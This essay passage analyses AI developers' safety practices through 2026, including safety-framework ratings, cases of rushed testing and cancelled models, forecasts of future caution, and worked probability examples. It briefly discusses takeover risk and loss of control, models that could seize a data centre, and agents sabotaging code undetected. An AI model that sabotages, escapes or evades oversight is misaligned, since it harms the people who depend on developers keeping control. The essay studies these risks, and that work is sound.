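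Small changes in the scores mean little, because the institute has added indicators and changed its panel slightly. In 2026 it added an indicator on safety incidents, which probably lowered xAI's score because of the sexual images. For the first time, xAI also did not return the institute's survey, so some of the drop in its score may reflect the missing survey rather than worse practice. Another indicator gives credit for endorsing a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, although a company can reject such a ban and still test its models carefully.

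### What the cases leave out

The 19 cases are a biased sample. Unhappy staff have a reason to tell reporters about a rushed test, and a company has a reason to announce a sacrifice, but a model released on time with an adequate report attracts little coverage. If a company postpones a launch for two weeks so that its testers can finish, outsiders will probably never hear of it. The cases may therefore exaggerate how often developers put launch dates ahead of testing. They may also make each company look more erratic than it is, since they consist mostly of its best and worst moments. Zhu's count is much less prone to this bias because it started from every framework version that the developers had published.

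Some companies also attract far more attention than others. Fourteen of the rows involve OpenAI or Anthropic, one involves Meta, and none involve a Chinese developer.

The index is useful because it covers omissions as well as events. The Future of Life Institute reports that no company ran trials of how much its current flagship model helps people do harm, although Anthropic had measured this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use, and no other company disclosed as much. Neither omission caused a scandal, and both fit the first pattern.

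A second rating covers only what companies have written. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks for the organisation SaferAI. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave less credit for "may" than for "will". Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. (*The current bottleneck is political will* gives a top score of 35%, probably from another round of the ratings.)

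Both ratings put Anthropic and OpenAI first and, like the cases, indicate that developers prepare poorly for dangers they have not yet met. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%, and no framework scored above 10% for finding kinds of risk that nobody had listed. In the index, no company scored above a D+ for preparing for extreme risks from future systems. The panel also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. This helps correct Zhu's count for Meta, because the company added dozens of commitments while retreating on one of the most important.

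xAI shows how far a written promise can be from conduct. It shares the top score, 75%, for promising to publish information about risks, yet it released Grok 4 without a safety report. Stelling and colleagues warn of exactly this problem and cite the same case. Their third-highest score, 24%, went to G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates whose framework SaferAI had helped to write.

The ratings and the cases differ most on Google. The table lists Google only for disclosing something late and credits it with no act of restraint. Yet the index's panel gave it the same C+ for risk assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI. Google may test about as carefully as they do but be worse at disclosure, or it may have held models back without announcing it. Public evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

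Meta has doubled its score since 2024 and now ranks fourth. Its new framework describes threats in more detail, but reviewers criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. A lack of public complaints from Meta's staff is therefore weak evidence that they are satisfied, as it was at OpenAI before May 2024.

Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have no published safety framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, Z.ai and the French developer Mistral had promised one at the Seoul summit. Breaking that promise was a clearer lapse than Google's late report. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments. Low scores are harder to interpret for Chinese companies, because Chinese law already requires security assessments before release, so they have less reason to make voluntary promises. But no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses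 the catastrophic risks that Western frameworks cover, so the law does not replace such frameworks. Reviewers praised Alibaba for disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave, and Z.ai was the only one of the three to answer the institute's survey.

Mistral objected that the index does not suit a developer whose models anyone can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is fair for some safeguards, but it doesn't excuse a lack of disclosure. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, developers of open models scored better on average than developers of closed ones, although the open developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta finished in the bottom half.

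Neither rating can replace the cases. The institute cannot check what companies tell it, and it has too little information to grade how well they protect their model weights. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic delayed its next model. Those decisions might not count for much in a later edition either, because none of the 37 indicators directly covers whether a company has ever delayed or withheld a model for safety.

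## Whether past conduct predicts future caution

People who follow AI developers closely have made very different forecasts from the same record. Some expect the companies to stay reckless, some expect them to be about as careful as their rivals allow, and others expect them to become more careful as the danger becomes obvious. The events of 2026 at least partly test each view.

### Careless companies that succeed

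Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that reckless companies aren't necessarily incompetent, so carelessness may not stop a company from building the most dangerous AI models. They make this case in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's management knew about flaws in the 737 MAX's flight control system and played them down, and crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Both companies are still giants in very competitive industries. Yudkowsky and Soares think cutting corners helped the companies sell products sooner and more cheaply, and may have benefited them even though they got caught.

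Two hand-picked survivors can't show that cutting corners usually leads to success, since a fair test would also count the companies that cut corners and failed. But the argument requires only that a careless company can succeed, and xAI is an example from the AI industry. It won a contract from the US Department of Defense in July 2025, the same month its chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Cautious companies can succeed too, since Anthropic has both the highest safety ratings and some of the best models.

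Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that even the more cautious companies are reckless, and that Anthropic looks good only because observers are "grading on a curve". In a normal industry, they write, nobody would praise the restraint of a company whose chief executive thought its technology had a 10–25% chance of causing a civilisation-level catastrophe. By the standards of aviation or nuclear power, they are probably right. But they believe that no company could build superintelligence safely with anything like today's methods, so they would call any company that kept trying reckless. Their verdict doesn't help much to predict which developer will run a test or delay a launch.

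When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, Yudkowsky asked people, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, to judge his cynicism only by how things end up, not by promises or early signs of hope. This is a good rule for promises, but it also means that a completed act of restraint, such as OpenAI never releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, should count against the cynics. One reader asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty in advance. The question was fair because a forecaster deserves credit only for a prediction that could have failed.

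Shlegeris's advice to plan for a rushed, unreasonable developer is easier to defend, because it doesn't require most developers to be like that. In *Ten people on the inside* he calls the scenario "scarily plausible" and worries that too much planning assumes a responsible developer with a large lead. Someone who thought a careless developer only 30% likely could still sensibly prepare for one if few others were doing so. Shlegeris recommends safety measures that need few resources and hardly affect anyone else's work, since managers would quickly undo the rest. A commenter replied that almost no useful measure leaves everyone else's work untouched. If so, the few worried employees at a careless company will achieve less than Shlegeris hopes.

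### Caution that depends on rivals

Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's change of policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he did not believe a policy like Anthropic's would lead any frontier developer to slow down significantly on its own. He added that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

He also feared that if a company stopped while its evidence was as ambiguous as Anthropic's on biological weapons, it might seem to be raising a false alarm. This "grey zone" can last a long time. Anthropic had been in it for more than nine months, and even a well-resourced randomised trial had not produced compelling evidence that the danger was high.

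Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, said more bluntly in *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* that the heads of AI companies "only want to do the non-unilateral things". That autumn, Anthropic did a few unilateral things, including the six-week training delay, so it is false that companies never slow down alone. The delay does not refute Karnofsky's forecast, because Anthropic's policy did not require it and six weeks may not be "significant". But a forecast that allows for short delays, and for long ones with some other motive, is hard to refute.

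Karnofsky gives an example of care that didn't depend on rivals. He believes Anthropic's defenses against jailbreaks became stronger than they would have been without its policy, because a public goal led many busy departments to cooperate. In his view, companies respond best to targets that are ambitious but achievable. This suggests that a company will take more care when it can meet a standard and keep selling its models than when meeting the standard would require it to stop selling them.

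Even if caution depends on rivals, the result need not be a race. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, imagines two countries competing to build superintelligence. The risk of extinction is 50% if you build it first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither of you rushes. To work out what each side should do, we also need to know how much you care about who wins. Suppose that extinction is worth 0 to you, a world led by your rival 0.5, a shared one 0.75 and one led by you 1, and that each side has an even chance of winning if both rush. (These values are only for illustration.) Your expected results are then:

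| | Rival rushes | Rival goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| You rush | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| You go slowly | 0.20 | 0.675 |

In Carlsmith's version, which game theorists call a stag hunt, a company does better by rushing if its rival rushes and by going slowly if its rival goes slowly. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would do better by rushing whatever its rival did. A stag hunt has two stable outcomes, and the players' expectations of each other help decide which one they reach, so a company that insists its rivals will race can help make that true.

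However, Carlsmith points out that some players may not believe in the danger. With the same values, a rival that puts the risk of extinction at zero does better by rushing, whatever you do. Karnofsky thinks some of today's companies would exploit a pause by rushing ahead, so he rejects the hopeful version of the game.

AI companies have followed each other toward both more and less caution. After Anthropic promised to bring in outside evaluators, OpenAI did the same. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he deliberately encourages such imitation by asking recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. But Anthropic also adopted a looser policy after OpenAI and Google had made some of their own safeguards depend on what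 competitors did.

OpenAI and Anthropic also did not reach an informal truce after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic respond by holding back its next top models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded Astra or Sol, or another developer caught up. OpenAI released an upgraded Sol at about the same time, and by mid-November both companies were selling new flagship models.

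### Caution that grows with visible danger

Matthew Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) is an early statement of the hopeful view. Barnett expected society to give AI "something approaching both the attention and diligence it deserves". He saw clear signs against the assumption, made in many stories about AI catastrophe, that society will notice the danger too late or do little about it. One of those signs was President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

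Barnett's general prediction matched events better in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Altman had called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

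Amodei thought slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he compares research on those weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The break-in and the faster pace of research later changed his mind. If he is right about 2023, the lack of a pause that year is weak evidence of how he will behave when a pause would be useful.

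Sceptics doubted the executives would follow through. Business Standard's *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026) called their statements little more than "performative virtue signalling" and noted that AI companies had issued about $320 billion in bonds that year. Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, warned that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. The sceptics were only partly right. Two and a half months later, OpenAI had cancelled a flagship and Anthropic had delayed a training run, but there was no binding agreement to slow down.

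*AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026), an editorial in The Korea Times, argued that the break-ins came mostly from flaws in oversight and engineering that known security practices could fix. This is reassuring about the technology, but if known practices would have prevented the break-ins, several of the world's best-funded developers had failed to apply them.

Paul Christiano is much more worried. He helped invent the technique of training models on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. On 9 November he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in lectures included in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He said the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest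 way they could. He hopes the actual chance is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to go that fast. But he considers the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses.

Christiano therefore already assumes that developers will take some care, but he expects it to be too little. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He gave no overall figure in November, so it isn't clear how much his estimate had risen.

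The hopeful view also depends on a warning incident that is frightening enough to change behavior, small enough to survive, and early enough to leave time for repairs. The Hugging Face break-in met the first two conditions. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts there will be enough time, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks even a careful American industry would probably need an international agreement.

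### How the future will differ from the record

**Higher stakes.** Developers have mostly cut corners on models that could not do much harm. A company that rushed its tests in 2024 might take more time over a model that could seize control of a data centre, so the record probably understates how careful developers will be. But future models will also require more care, so developers could become much more careful and still fall further short of what is needed. An extra week might have been enough for GPT-4o, whereas Lifland is talking about years.

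Tighter competition and faster research both push developers towards less care. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of capabilities and trailed it by three points on another, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. When leads are this small, a short delay can lose a company first place. Faster research means that each delay gives up more progress. At twice the normal pace, a six-week delay gives up as much as twelve weeks used to. If automated research let one company pull far ahead, it could use some of that lead to work on safety, but its leaders would have to want to.

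The record mostly covers OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the highest safety ratings. In October, Mowshowitz suggested in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Google and Meta might be becoming more competitive. Both have lower ratings and thinner public records, so the possibility that one of them takes the lead makes a forecast somewhat more pessimistic and much less certain.

Governments can make even a careless company stop. American officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, according to Fortune (2026). Such intervention pushes developers towards more care, but the politics are hard to predict. In February, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that safety policies like Anthropic's were now extremely unlikely to turn into regulation. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers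 call for AI slowdown* reports that by September, House Democrats wanted to cancel a recess to pass AI rules and a Republican senator had proposed compulsory "kill switches". President Trump called the warnings about AI "a hoax". Rules may also produce paperwork rather than care. Mowshowitz doubts that a law could require risk reports that a determined company could not game.

Most of the record concerns models that developers had released or meant to release, but the most dangerous use may be inside the company, before customers, reporters or outside testers know that a model exists. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker. Secrecy reduces the pressure to be careful, because nobody outside can object. A company has a selfish reason to stop its agents from sabotaging its code, but this incentive helps only with sabotage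 it can detect.

A company's past caution predicts less once the people responsible for it have gone, whatever the reason. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in October. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reports that OpenAI also fired three safety researchers at about that time. New owners can matter too. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so its leaders now face public investors who may care more about growth. This probably pushes the company towards less care, though filings such as its prospectus also make care easier to observe.

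### A worked example

Suppose a developer has shortened its testing to meet a launch date, but has also cancelled a nearly finished model because of safety concerns. A forecaster wants to classify it as high-assurance, rushed reasonable or rushed unreasonable. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Kind of developer | Probability before | Chance of squeezing tests | Chance of cancelling | Product | Probability after |
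|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-assurance | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.11 |
| Rushed reasonable | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.71 |
| Rushed unreasonable | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.17 |

The product in each row is the three numbers before it multiplied together. Dividing each product by the sum of the products, 0.14, gives the last column. The forecaster is now fairly confident that the developer is a rushed reasonable one. But the two acts don't help the forecaster distinguish a high-assurance developer from a rushed unreasonable one, because either type would produce this mixed record 8% of the time.

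The forecaster has also learned almost nothing about what the developer will do next. Before seeing either act, the chance that it would cancel a dangerous model was

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.39

The forecast is still 0.39 after the lapse and the sacrifice because their effects on it cancel out, though together they have made the forecaster surer of the developer's character.

A pessimist who began with probabilities of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.6 would end with 0.03, 0.57 and 0.39. The pessimist would now agree that the developer was most likely reasonable but rushed. However, the pessimist's probability that the developer was unreasonable would still be more than twice the first forecaster's.

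The calculation assumes that, for a given kind of developer, one act doesn't make the other more likely. That is wrong if the two acts share a cause. A serious break-in, for example, might take testers away from one launch and frighten managers into cancelling another. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an incident that would make any developer do both. The chance of seeing both acts is then 0.2 plus 0.8 times the earlier figure, or 26% for the two extreme kinds and 36% for a rushed reasonable developer. The probabilities become 0.17, 0.58 and 0.25, which removes nearly two-thirds of the update towards "rushed reasonable".

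OpenAI may also have given up little by cancelling. It hoped to reuse GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for later versions, and Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, according to Mowshowitz. If cancelling gives up little, careless developers will do it too. Suppose the three kinds of developer would cancel with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The probabilities that the developer is of each kind are then 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40, so the chance that it is unreasonable is more than double the earlier 0.17. The chance that it would cancel the next model, if that meant giving up a lot, falls from 0.39 to 0.30.

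Finally, the developer may change before the decision that matters, or another company may replace it as the leader. If there is a 30% chance of this, and the forecaster would then have to return to the original probabilities, the first result becomes 0.14, 0.65 and 0.21. A longer record of the same company would not remove this uncertainty.

### The least careful developer

A forecast for one company is not enough if several can build dangerous models. Suppose there are five such companies and each has an independent 20% chance of being careless. The chance that at least one is careless is

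1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 0.67

So at least one developer is probably careless, even though any given company probably isn't. The chance of a catastrophe is lower, because a careless developer may not cause one. If each careless developer had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 10%, compared with 2% if only one company could build such models.

The companies are not really independent, because they hire from the same pool of people, face the same competition and read about each other's accidents. If the same pressures made either all five careless or none of them, the chance of at least one careless developer would be only 20%, but if one was careless, all five would be.

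Developers also differ in how careful they are, which raises the chance that at least one is careless, for a given average. If the five chances of carelessness are 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5%, they still average 20%, but the chance of at least one careless developer rises to 74%. Making the two most careful developers perfect would reduce it only to 71%, whereas halving the least careful developer's chance would reduce it to 55%.

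Shlegeris's advice depends on whether a careless AI company is well ahead of its rivals or level with them. If it is well ahead, its more responsible rivals should perhaps concentrate on safety research that it can adopt. If it is level with them, its worried staff should concentrate on stopping their employer from causing a disaster, since others can do the research.

The same arithmetic limits how much one country's laws can reduce the risk. If a law made four of the five unequal companies perfectly careful but did not apply to the worst one, the chance that at least one developer would be careless would still be 60%.
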